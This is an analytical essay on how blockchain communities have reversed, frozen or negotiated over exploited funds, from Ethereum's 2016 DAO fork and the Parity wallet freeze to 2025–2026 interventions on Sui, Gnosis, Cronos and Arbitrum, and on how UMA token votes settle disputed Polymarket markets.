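In Buterin's account, a loose vote of this kind works as a signal. Each person wants to be on the chain that everyone else will use, so people look for signs of where the others are going. These signs include a lopsided vote, the developers' views, established norms and the plans of exchanges and miners.

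The behaviour of one mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings, fits this well. Its members voted 65 percent against the fork, measured by computing power. The operator supported the fork anyway, because the other big pools did and he did not want to risk his members' income on a chain that would probably die. (Some members suspected that an opponent had rented machines to swing the vote, and one said that a customer had paid him about 50 percent more than mining earned.)

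On the day of the fork, Buterin reported that roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain. Reijers and colleagues put the figure at 89 percent. The Block gives 85 percent as the result of a vote by ether holders on 20 July, but it seems to have confused the miners' share with the result of the coin vote. Six days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Ethereum Foundation would put its resources into the forked chain, which kept the name Ethereum. He noted that most software would select it by default. Users who only installed updates were therefore, in effect, counted as supporting the fork.

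### The people who stayed behind

Some miners kept adding blocks to the old chain, on which the attacker still had the ether. Its supporters called it Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence thanks the Ethereum Foundation for its work and commits the community to a chain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". It describes the blockchain as "absolute truth". The mention of fraud is odd, since the old chain let the attacker keep the ether, but the principle is consistent, because people who can correct a record for good reasons can also change it for bad ones.

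Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both chains. The chains used the same transaction format, so at first, if Alice paid Bob on one of them, Bob could copy her signed message to the other and collect a second time. Buterin advised users to move their two balances to separate addresses. Poloniex, whose operator had warned against a reversal, soon listed the old chain's coin, Classic ether, which started trading at about two dollars. At that price the attacker's 3.6 million Classic ether was worth some seven million dollars.

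The Robin Hood group also ended up with a large amount of ether on the old chain. Junion reports that it sent 2.9 million Classic ether to Poloniex to exchange for new ether, hoping to push the old coin's price down. The group had taken the money for safekeeping, and many of its owners might have supported the old chain. About 14 percent had been exchanged when Poloniex froze the rest. Poloniex later returned the frozen coins, and the group set up a refund contract for The DAO's investors on the old chain too.

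Buterin considers the freedom to leave a chain to be the foundation of blockchain governance, because it stops a majority from forcing hostile changes on anyone. In 2016 that freedom let objectors keep their coins and the original rules on Ethereum Classic, but most of the developers, users and value went with the chain that reversed the theft. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, puts Ethereum Classic's market value at far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's. That ratio reflects which chain people preferred to use, perhaps largely because others were using it, and doesn't show whether taking the ether from the attacker was right.

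Leaving also works only for assets that exist entirely on the chain. A split duplicates a token that stands for a dollar in a bank but not the dollar itself, so the issuer has to decide which copy to honour. Ethereum carried few such tokens in 2016 but now carries many, so most of what a dissenting minority owned would be worthless on its side of a split.

### A library that anyone could destroy

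Ethereum's users faced a similar request after November 2017. Parity, which made a popular version of the node software, also offered a group wallet that released ether only when several key-holders approved. To save gas, each wallet contained little code of its own and ran the code of one shared library contract, much as a proxy runs the code of a second contract.

The library had a function for setting a wallet's owners, which worked only once per contract. Parity had not run it on the library itself. A user did, became the library's owner, and called another function that made the library self-destruct. The user described this as an accident. The wallets still held about 514,000 ether in all, but they relied on an address that no longer had any code, so they could receive money but not send it.

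In 2018, a Parity employee proposed a fix, EIP-999, which would have made the wallets work again by putting a corrected copy of the library at the old address. It was a milder intervention than the 2016 fork because it would not have moved any balances. But a coin vote rejected it, and Ethereum's developers never included it in an upgrade.

### Why the answers differed

Nobody doubted what the wallets' owners had intended. If clear intent were enough to override the code, EIP-999 should have passed more easily than the DAO fork, so something else must explain the difference.

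The most obvious possible explanation for the different outcomes is size. Sirer recalls that the attacker had 5 percent of all ether and that another 10 percent was at risk, enough to threaten the whole system. The frozen wallets held about half a percent. But the price of ether had risen so much that they were worth around $150 million, about what The DAO had raised. The share of the network with a stake in the outcome therefore seems to have mattered more than the dollar amount. GitHub's *Modify Contract Code* records a much smaller case, a request to free 4 ether. One developer answered that the amount didn't justify permanently cluttering everyone's software, but welcomed the request as a way to find out which cases would justify a change.

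The deadline probably mattered as much. In July 2016 the attacker would soon be able to start taking the money out, so refusing to decide favoured the attacker. Parity's ether would stay where it was, so people who were unsure could wait without hurting anyone but the owners. A proposal that needs nearly everyone's active support tends to lose when everyone can wait.

The theft gave the DAO fork a moral purpose that an accident could not, since doing nothing would have rewarded the thief and left them with a large holding in a young network. But the fork also meant confiscating a balance, while repairing a library under EIP-999 would not have. People who objected to the DAO fork as a seizure therefore had less reason to object to EIP-999. Its failure suggests that many voters cared more about the precedent than about who would lose.

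Insiders stood to gain from a rescue in both cases. People close to the Ethereum Foundation had invested in The DAO, and the largest of the frozen wallets belonged to a project led by Parity's founder. But The DAO had thousands of investors, while the Parity wallets numbered in the hundreds, and Parity was asking for help after writing the faulty code itself. An ether holder with no money in either could more easily see the second request as a problem for others to solve.

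Finally, the network had matured since 2016. Supporters of the DAO fork could call it a one-off by a project in its infancy, but a second rescue would have made it a practice, with many others applying for the same help. A draft standard among the Ethereum Improvement Proposals set out a fixed format and objective tests for such requests. It acknowledged that they were "almost never successful", and attributed this to the fact that each one was improvised and required subjective judgment. Opinion has hardened since. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports that when Buterin asked on Twitter how much ether a hack would have to put at stake to justify another such fork, most respondents said that no amount would. A Twitter poll is weak evidence, though, of what respondents would do with their own money at risk.

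The two cases differ in all these respects, so they can't show which was decisive. The deadline and the share of ether at stake seem the strongest reasons for acting in 2016, and the fear that rescues would become standing practice seems the strongest reason for refusing in 2018. Buterin's essay lists non-interference with applications among the norms that should guide such choices, but he would not write it into the code. He argues that a line of code could not protect even Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins, because miners could introduce a second currency, make it interchangeable with the first and double the supply without breaking that line. He wants people to be able to reject a change that follows the letter of a norm but violates its spirit. That leaves Ethereum's most basic rules to the same kind of judgment that The DAO's investors had tried to do without.

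## Later freezes, forks, counter-exploits and negotiated returns

While Ethereum's users turned against rescues, people on other blockchains kept attempting them. They froze stolen assets, moved them without the holder's signature, or paid exploiters to return them. Most rescues began as a race to stop the exploiter from moving the money to another blockchain, where the people who run the first one couldn't reach it. Exploiters usually move money between blockchains through a bridge, a service that locks assets on one chain and issues tokens for them on another.

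### Sui's validators take back the Cetus money

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about 223 million dollars from Cetus, a decentralised exchange on the Sui blockchain. iTiger's *Sui community approves on-chain vote to recover funds frozen* (2025) attributes the theft to a flaw in third-party code. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attacker bridged roughly 61 million dollars to Ethereum. Sui's validators then froze the two accounts that held the other 162 million.

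The freeze kept that money on Sui but did not return it, since only the attacker had the keys to the accounts. Cetus therefore asked for a vote on changing Sui's software. Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* explains that, for each of the two accounts, the new software would let another address act as the attacker's address in a single transaction. The software would identify that transaction by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, and would reject any other. Sui's validators would thus accept a substitute for the attacker's signature, whereas Ethereum's 2016 fork had changed the balances directly.

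Validators' votes counted in proportion to the currency that they and their backers had deposited as stake. The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake took part, not counting abstentions, and yes votes outweighed no votes, so support from little more than a quarter of the stake could have been enough. Yes votes made up 90.9 percent of the stake. Coinlive reports that 1.5 percent abstained and 7.2 percent did not take part, which leaves about 0.4 percent for no. The vote could have lasted a week, but the organisers closed it after the minimum two days because the remaining stake could no longer change the result.

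This vote gave a far clearer mandate than Ethereum's low-turnout coin vote of 2016. But the validators had already frozen the accounts, so the only choice was between returning the money to the victims and leaving it frozen. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many people wanted validators to be able to freeze accounts. Ordinary holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one, if they noticed within two days. The Sui Foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral, but it also ran the vote, lent Cetus money for repayments and held two of the six keys to the wallet that received the funds.

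Any four of those six keys could release money. Cetus held two, and the security firm OtterSec held two and had to check that each payment matched "the intent of the publicly stated plan". The voting rules, by contrast, were defined by code. The foundation described them in English but added that "the authoritative description remains the smart contract source code", much as The DAO had told its investors.

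In September 2026, validators of the Cosmos Hub intervened after an attacker won a vote on Neutron, a connected blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June. According to White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the attacker spent 20,200 dollars on Neutron voting tokens, enough to take control of two applications holding 9.5 million dollars. The attacker moved 1.8 million dollars to Ethereum. The validators then halted the Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million ATOM, its currency, from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of companies that run validators.

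The attacker had bought tokens and voted with them, as the rules allowed. A falling token price had made it possible to buy control of 9.5 million dollars for 20,200 dollars, which nobody had intended. The halt also stopped everyone else on Cosmos Hub from making payments for a day.

### Gnosis Chain forks for nine million dollars

Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains, lost about 128 million dollars in November 2025, or 150 million by another count. Yellow's *Gnosis Chain Hard Fork Recovers $9.4M From November Balancer Exploit* traces the loss to a rounding error in one type of pool. If a hypothetical trade should cost 1.9 units but the code drops the fraction and charges 1, the trader saves nearly half the price. Nobody would notice a missing fraction on a trade of a million units, but an attacker can make many tiny trades.

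About $9.4 million of the proceeds of the Balancer hack was on Gnosis Chain, whose validators froze the funds through an emergency soft fork that restricted transfers over the bridge. Returning the money required a hard fork. Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at the company that built the chain, announced the fork on 12 December. Validators had until 22 December to install the new software, and a majority did. DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* reports that the developers wanted users to have their money by Christmas and postponed an update that would have kept the chain compatible with Ethereum.

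Proof-of-stake penalties, which are meant to keep validators in agreement, also discouraged them from rejecting the Gnosis fork. In 2016 a miner who disliked Ethereum's fork could keep mining the old chain, but a Gnosis validator who stayed on the old chain would be absent from the majority's chain and face penalties there, ranging from suspended rewards to the possible loss of part of the deposit. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* quotes Schommers' warning that nodes that did not follow the majority "will get penalized".

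Schommers denied that the fork affected the chain's immutability, because it left the history alone. The fork did leave the history alone, as Ethereum's did in 2016, but the critics were worried about whether a majority could move a balance without its holder's signature, and it could. Ignas, a pseudonymous co-founder of a DeFi studio, thought the soft fork had already done the damage, whatever happened in December.

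One forum user complained of "unequal treatment" because the victims of earlier hacks had received no fork. I think this is the hardest objection to answer.

Lefteris Karapetsas, the founder of a portfolio-tracking tool, defended the fork by arguing that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". But the same argument could have been made for the earlier victims, so it does not explain why only Balancer's users deserved a fork. Several participants asked for fixed rules, and a Gnosis executive promised to start drafting some in late January. Schommers himself wrote that validators should eventually lose the power to censor transactions.

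Cronos validators went further after the manipulation of Tectonic's token on 30 August 2026, halting the chain and restarting it from the last block before the attack. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, counts 10,961 erased blocks, covering an hour and 54 minutes. By Daodu's figures, at the high end of the estimates, the attacker had borrowed $120.4 million. The rollback recovered $111.2 million, and $9.19 million had already been moved to other chains.

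Buterin had ruled out this kind of rollback in 2016. It was quick to prepare because it needed no list of the attacker's accounts and no refund contract, but people who had never used Tectonic lost nearly two hours of payments and trades. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are protected from such rollbacks mainly because thousands of independent miners or validators are hard to coordinate.

### Oasis changes its contracts under a court order

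The money stolen from Wormhole was recovered in February 2023 without a fork or a vote. Wormhole is a bridge between Ethereum and other chains, including Solana. A year earlier, an attacker had created 120,000 tokens, each redeemable for one ether, without depositing any ether, and had exchanged them for other users' ether, worth about 325 million dollars. Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the stolen ether within a day. Tai Mo Shan, the company that put up the replacement ether, received the rights to the stolen assets in return. Wormhole offered the attacker a 10-million-dollar reward for returning the money but got no reply.

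In January 2023 the attacker began depositing the proceeds in Oasis, an application for borrowing against collateral, run by the English company Oazo Apps. Smith's *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter* reconstructs the events from the public record. Nine minutes after opening the main vault, the attacker switched on an automatic stop-loss, which gave an Oasis contract permission to manage the vault. That contract was a proxy, and any four of twelve key-holders could replace the code it ran.

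Tai Mo Shan learned of this power and applied to the High Court in London. On 21 February the court ordered Oazo to take "all necessary steps" to seize the assets, according to *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024). Tai Mo Shan was not accusing Oazo of the theft, but Oazo was able to reach the assets. The counter-exploit took place the same day:

1. Four key-holders added a new signer, which Smith believes Jump controlled.
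2. The new signer reduced the waiting period for changes to zero.
3. It replaced the contract that checked permissions with one that approved its requests, and installed another that could empty a vault.
4. It moved the attacker's collateral and debt to a new vault that belonged to the key-holders.
5. It restored the original contracts, and lost its signing rights after an hour and 53 minutes.

Jump then appears to have repaid the attacker's loans of about 78 million dollars to release the collateral. This left 140 million dollars at the prices of the time, according to Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). Fountain Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Tai Mo Shan, reports in *US$400m proceeds of a highly publicised crypto hack successfully recovered* (2024) that the assets later rose in value to more than 400 million dollars.

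Anyone who thinks the code as written should govern has little reason to object to the seizure, because the attacker had signed the permission and the public code showed that the key-holders could change what it permitted. But every other customer who used the automatic features had signed the same permission. Oasis said its access existed "with the sole intention to protect user assets", as OODA Loop reports, yet it had used that access to take a user's assets. A court order is a good reason for doing so, but the same key-holders controlled the waiting period that might have warned customers.

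The first order was temporary, and the question of ownership went to a court in New York. Tai Mo Shan relied on equitable subrogation, a doctrine that lets someone who has covered another person's loss take over that person's claim. It won by default in March 2024 and asked the English court to enforce the judgment. In *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Persons Unknown*, the judge, Pelling (2024), allowed it to notify the unknown attackers by sending their wallets tokens with a link to the court papers.

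Nobody answered the claim, so in July Pelling (2024), in *Tai Mo Shan Limited v Oazo Apps Limited*, gave judgment without examining the merits, as is normal in such cases. Tai Mo Shan wanted the assets at once because their value had swung between about 150 and 500 million dollars, but Pelling made it wait three more days in case the attackers wished to object. The courts therefore never had to consider a defence that Wormhole's code had permitted the withdrawals.

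In April 2026, after a theft of $292 million from Kelp DAO, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on Ethereum, froze part of the stolen funds without a published court order. Nine of the council's twelve members can together replace Arbitrum's core contracts. The council added a function that could send transactions in another address's name, used it once and then removed it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that this moved 30,766 ether from the attacker's account to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it. The ether was worth $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). On Arbitrum's forum, most people who replied approved, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less obvious case.

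### Mango's token holders make a deal

Mango's token holders could not take back what Eisenberg had withdrawn in October 2022, so they bargained for it. He made the first offer, through Mango's voting system. According to the law firm McMillan, he would return tokens worth 46 million dollars and keep 70 million as a bounty, and Mango would promise not to file criminal charges or freeze his assets. Fortune's *Mango Markets trading platform on Solana seemingly hit by exploit* (2022) reported that 99 percent of the votes were in favour the next morning. But only 33 million votes had been cast, about a third of the number required, and the proposal failed.

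A second proposal reversed the proportions, with the hacker returning roughly 67 million dollars and keeping 47 million, according to The Block's *Mango Markets community set to approve $47 million deal with hacker* (2022). The hacker's share was 41 percent of the total, whereas AMBCrypto puts the usual ceiling for such bounties at 10 percent. Mango's treasury would cover the remaining bad debt. The proposal passed within about four days of the trade, with nearly 97 percent in favour, according to The Defiant's *Mango DAO Votes To Let Hacker Keep Nearly $50M Of Stolen Funds*. Eisenberg returned the 67 million, and token holders then voted on using another 42 million to repay users, according to Blockworks' *Mango DAO Readies $42M to ‘Make Users Whole’*.

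Many voters wrote that they supported the deal because depositors would get all their money back. However, only MNGO holders could vote, so depositors without any had no say. The investor Tyler Reynolds called the result "moronic" because people already knew who the exploiter was and could have put pressure on him without paying.

The token holders also promised that they would "not pursue any criminal investigations or freezing of funds". That promise bound only them. In the United States the government brings criminal cases in its own name, so a victim cannot call off a prosecution. Prosecutors charged Eisenberg in January 2023, and TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025) covers the outcome of his trial. The two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, were not parties to the deal and also pursued him.

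Despite the promise, Mango Labs, a company behind the exchange, also sued Eisenberg, according to Blockworks' *DAO behind Mango Markets votes for SEC settlement*. McMillan questions whether settlements of this kind are valid. It is unclear whom a vote by anonymous token holders binds, and people who agree to terms while the other side has their money can later argue that they had no real choice.

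Exploiters in 2026 settled for less. In September, self-described "whitehats" (well-intentioned hackers) withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin from Liquid Network, a chain connected to Bitcoin. White reports that they returned 3,400, worth about 272 million dollars, and kept the remaining 15 percent. The exchange service Near Intents paid nothing after a theft of 3.8 million dollars. According to White, in *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*, it told the attacker, "We have identified you, sir", and the attacker returned everything the next day. The project then ended its investigation. Three bargains are weak evidence, but the last fits Reynolds' view that an exploiter whose name is known has less to bargain with.

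### Who decided, and who could object

| Case | Who held the power | How fast | Evidence of intent | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetus on Sui | Validators, voting by stake | Freeze soon after the theft, vote finished in a week | Cetus's request and the general view that this was theft | Validators by voting no, other holders by moving their stake |
| Balancer on Gnosis Chain | Validators, by installing software | Freeze in November, return on 22 December | A known rounding error, with no formal inquiry | Anyone on the forum, and validators at the risk of penalties |
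| Wormhole money in Oasis | Oasis's key-holders, under a court order | A year after the theft, but on the day of the order | Sworn statements and an assignment of rights, never contested | The attackers, by coming to court |
| Mango Markets | Token holders and the exploiter | About four days | None needed for a bargain | Token holders by voting no, but not depositors as such |

Nobody in these four cases inquired much into what the code's authors had meant. This hardly mattered for Cetus, Balancer and Wormhole, because the authors clearly did not intend to let a stranger empty an exchange or a bridge. The intent was in real doubt only at Mango, where the deal let both sides avoid the question.

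Because they were small groups, Arbitrum's council and Sui's validators could stop an attacker before all the money left, whereas a full debate would have taken days. A mistaken freeze is much easier to undo than a completed transfer to somebody else. This is a reason to let a few people freeze assets quickly but require a slower decision before anyone transfers them. Sui, Gnosis and Arbitrum separated the two steps, but Cronos did not.

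The slower decision still needs to give the accused a hearing. If Sui's validators had mistaken an innocent account holder for the attacker, that person would have had no right to reply before the vote and would have had to persuade the same validators who had frozen the account. Only the Wormhole attackers had a formal chance to contest the claim before a judge, and they would probably have had to reveal their identities to do so.

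## How token votes settle disputes over wording in prediction markets

The people who froze or returned stolen money rarely had to work out what a contract meant, because the theft was usually plain. That question can be unavoidable in prediction markets, where people bet on events by buying tokens. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a token for the right answer pays 1 dollar and a token for the wrong answer pays nothing. A smart contract holds the money, but the condition for paying it out is written in ordinary English, and no program can tell from the blockchain whether, for example, a president wore a suit. When traders disagree about the answer, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and their vote serves as the contract's oracle, as a price feed does for a lender.

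### From a proposed answer to a vote

Every market has a title and a set of rules, which name a source for the answer, an end date and the treatment of unusual cases. Polymarket's *Resolution* warns traders that the rules decide the result, whatever the title suggests. UMA's *FAQs* and UMA's *DVM 2.0* describe the voting. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically 750 dollars.
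2. For two hours, anyone may dispute the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands and the market pays out.
3. The first dispute only starts a new round with a new proposal. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders.
4. For one or two days, people post evidence and argue on UMA's Discord server.
5. Holders who have staked their tokens, meaning deposited them with UMA, vote in proportion to their stake. They have 24 hours to submit a concealed vote and another 24 to reveal it.
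6. An answer wins if 65 percent of all staked tokens back it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question goes to another round.
7. Voters who backed a different answer, or did not vote, lose 0.1 percent of their stake for each such vote. The voters who backed the winning answer share that money.

Besides "Yes" and "No", voters can choose "too early" or an even split, which pays 50 cents per token. The winner of a dispute recovers their own bond and receives half of the other side's. A disputer can therefore gain 375 dollars or lose 750, so they can expect a profit from the bonds alone only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. A trader with a large position has much more to gain and may dispute even with a weak case.

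*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, about 1 percent. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 percent of 3,323 UMA votes ended in "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the event was over. Another 25 percent ended in "Yes", 19 percent in "No" and 2 percent in "unknown".

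### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion of 2022, and traders bet on whether he would wear a suit before July 2025. Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), a page that campaigned for "Yes", paraphrases the rule: "Yes" would win if somebody photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, and credible reporting confirmed it.

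On 24 June Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and black shirt. According to Vuk Digital, more than 50 news outlets called the outfit a suit, and so did Polymarket. Supporters of "Yes" told DL News that a suit jacket, a collared shirt and suit trousers make a suit by most definitions. The other side pointed to the unusual cut and to an identical market in May, which Bankless notes had ended in "No" after Zelensky wore a similar outfit. The menswear writer Derek Guy called the June outfit "both a suit and not a suit", according to Digital Money Box's *Zelenskyy Suit Controversy Ends in “No” on Polymarket, Traders Cry Foul*.

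The clause about reporting made matters worse because it can be read in two ways. It could mean that reporters decide whether the clothes were a suit, in which case 50 outlets had settled the question, or that their reports only establish what he wore, which left the voters to decide whether it counted as a suit.

UMA's holders voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives these shares:

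| Proposal disputed on | "No suit yet" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | – |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% |

The market closed at "No" on 8 July, after $242 million in trading volume. Less than that depended on the result, because volume counts a token again each time somebody resells it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* says UMA first ruled "Yes" and then reversed itself. The shares above suggest that the first "Yes" was only a proposal, which somebody then disputed.

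The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that losing traders accused UMA's largest holders of rigging the result. A 2025 survey of decentralised prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, found that five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes and thirteen controlled more than 65 percent, enough to pass any answer. But if the top five held the same share in July and all voted "No", about 88 percent of the remaining votes were also for "No". In that case, the largest holders did not overrule everyone else, although the others may have voted "No" because they expected the largest holders to.

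### Whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal

The other notorious dispute of 2025 involved less money and a clearer rule. In a market with a volume of about $7 million, traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The rules required official confirmation from both governments, according to Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet*. That left little room to argue that a government has "agreed" once it accepts the terms in talks. In late March, talks were continuing and neither side had signed anything. Somebody nevertheless proposed "Yes", others disputed it, and UMA's voters approved it.

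Coinlive reports that one holder cast 5 million votes, a quarter of the total, through several accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names a single account, BornTooLate.eth, with about 1.3 million tokens. The figures are compatible if that account was one of the several. A quarter of the votes is well short of the 65 percent threshold, so holders of at least another 40 percent of the stake must have voted the same way. The news report also found that nobody seemed to have made much money from the result, which is odd for a planned manipulation. Some voters may have believed in "Yes", and others may have guessed that it would win.

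Polymarket admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Liu and colleagues treat the case as a security failure because the contract paid out on an answer that anyone could have shown to be wrong from public evidence.

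### Why voters try to predict each other

UMA has no list of true answers against which to check a vote, so it counts the winning answer as correct. A voter with s tokens loses 0.001s by backing a losing answer and gains some amount g by backing the winner. If p is the voter's estimate of the chance that "Yes" will win, the expected results are:

- voting "Yes": p·g − (1 − p)·0.001s
- voting "No": (1 − p)·g − p·0.001s

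"Yes" is the better choice whenever p is above one half. The voter's own opinion of the suit matters only as a clue to what others will think. In the last vote on the suit, a holder of 10,000 tokens who voted "Yes" lost 10 tokens, whereas voting "No" would have earned about 0.7 tokens plus a share of the penalties on holders who didn't vote.

UMA acknowledges that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority", but argues that they can't copy each other because votes stay secret until everyone has voted. Each voter must then look for the answer that others will also find without consulting anyone. Such an answer is called a Schelling point, and the most obvious one is the truth. *SoK* more critically describes the same incentive as a Keynesian beauty contest, after the economist John Maynard Keynes's imagined newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other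 readers would pick.

Both descriptions can be right. If the question is who won the Super Bowl, every voter knows the answer and knows that the others know it, so predicting their votes and telling the truth lead to the same vote. The many "too early" votes are mostly like this. When a word has two reasonable meanings, voters need another clue to how others will vote. In the suit dispute, the May result was an excellent clue because everybody knew it and knew that everybody else did. A voter who privately thought the outfit was a suit still had good reason to vote "No". Courts follow precedent too. But a token vote produces only percentages, whereas a judge who follows an earlier case has to explain why it applies, and can depart from it if the rule before the court supports a different result.

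Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects more broadly that voters in a hard dispute may have no obvious answer to converge on. They cannot just choose the fair outcome, because fairness is often what the parties disagree about.

Secrecy during the vote also gives only limited protection. Voters argue in public before they vote, so a large holder can announce a position that smaller holders may follow. Bribery is also possible, because votes become public afterwards and a briber can check them. Suppose the true answer is "No", and a briber promises 20 tokens to each holder of 10,000 who votes "Yes" and loses. After the penalty of 10, the voter is still 10 tokens ahead, which is more than a winning "No" vote could earn. If "Yes" wins, the voter avoids the penalty for voting "No". "Yes" is therefore the better choice either way, and if enough voters see this, "Yes" wins and the briber pays nothing. UMA's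 list of known issues includes an attack of this type, a variation on one that Buterin had described, along with a proposed solution.

UMA relies mainly on a different deterrent, the loss voters would suffer on their own tokens. If they approved a false answer, the price of UMA tokens should collapse, and they could not sell in time because withdrawing their stake takes seven days. UMA concedes in its *DVM 2.0 FAQ* that attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something. The possible gain can also exceed any such loss. Liu and colleagues found that in 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, an attacker could have gained more than the value of the stake needed to control the vote.

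### Judges with money on the result

The 0.1 percent penalty for voting against the majority is small compared with what a voter may have bet. If a UMA token were worth 1 dollar, a voter with 100,000 tokens would lose 100 dollars, but might have bet thousands on the market. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions decided by UMA votes and found voters with active bets in 36. In all 36, they had voted for the answer they had bet on. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published the same month (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), found that at least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, according to a summary by The Defiant (2026). It also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The Journal found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute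 in five, a much smaller share than Barron's found, perhaps because the reporters matched wallets to bettors differently.

A vote that matches the voter's bet does not prove that the bet influenced the vote, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "No" will both bet and vote that way. Polymarket told Barron's that the penalties discourage false votes whatever else a voter owns, and UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the conflicts of interest were too small to matter. Lambur's reply is better, since a minor voter with a bet cannot change the result, but it doesn't apply to the ten largest wallets.

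A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to voting regularly on markets in which he held positions, and the group UMA.rocks removed him over allegations of market manipulation. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), he defended the practice to the Journal by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The remark is crude, but he has a point, because people who follow a question closely enough to judge it often have money on it.

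### Random juries at Kleros

Kleros, another blockchain system for settling disputes, draws a small jury at random from people who have staked its token, instead of letting every holder vote on every case. People with larger stakes are more likely to be picked. The losing party can appeal to a larger jury. Jurors still earn money by agreeing with the majority.

Drawing jurors at random makes it harder for a big holder to decide a particular case. Somebody with a quarter of the stake has about a 16 percent chance of filling at least two seats on a jury of three, and about a 7 percent chance of filling at least four of seven on appeal. For somebody with 60 percent of the stake, the chance rises from 65 to 71 percent, so appeals help only against those who own less than half. Random selection also means that jurors don't know whose opinions they should predict, which should push them towards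 the most obvious reading. But if there is no obvious reading, a larger jury will not find one. Oxford Law Blogs directs its objection at both Kleros and UMA.

### The disputes and changes of 2026

Traders disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket markets between January and mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran went into dispute over the word "permanent". The rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities, but the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine token holders had half the voting power.

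An $85 million dispute on Polymarket concerned Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin. Strategy sold some bitcoin before the market's deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards. The outcome depended on whether the rules referred to the sale itself or to public knowledge of it. UMA's voters upheld "No". In The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*, a trader who said he had lost $500,000 blames Polymarket more than the voters. He argues that Polymarket had changed the rules and that the voters had to apply them as written, however ridiculous they found the outcome. Two traders sued Polymarket in July, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026).

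Polymarket issues clarifications after trading has begun, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official ones. According to the company's documentation, they cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. UMA's voters could disregard a clarification that broke this rule, but a voter who expects the others to follow it will follow it too, so the rule protects traders only if Polymarket observes it.

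UMA also took more control of the procedure in 2026. According to OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited the new software, UMA owns a contract that connects its system to the second version of Polymarket's. Administrators can set the bond and the challenge period for each question and restrict who may propose an answer. In its documentation, Polymarket still invites anyone to propose one. Nechepurenko cautions that the existence of the power to restrict proposers doesn't show how often anyone has used it. Restrictions could prevent many premature proposals, which cause more than half of all votes, but they don't change the voters or their incentives.

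Liu and colleagues propose changing the incentives so that anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could pay to have a trusted reviewer examine it, and voters who had backed a false answer would forfeit enough stake to make cheating unprofitable. In simulations, a reward of about 120 dollars per dispute attracted enough voters in 99 percent of the markets that the available stake could secure. This would have helped in the minerals case but, as they acknowledge, not in the dispute over the suit, because nobody can fairly punish a wrong vote on a question that has no single right answer. For such questions, they recommend reducing the ambiguity before settlement through clearer wording, named sources, cutoff times, rules for unusual cases and timely clarifications.

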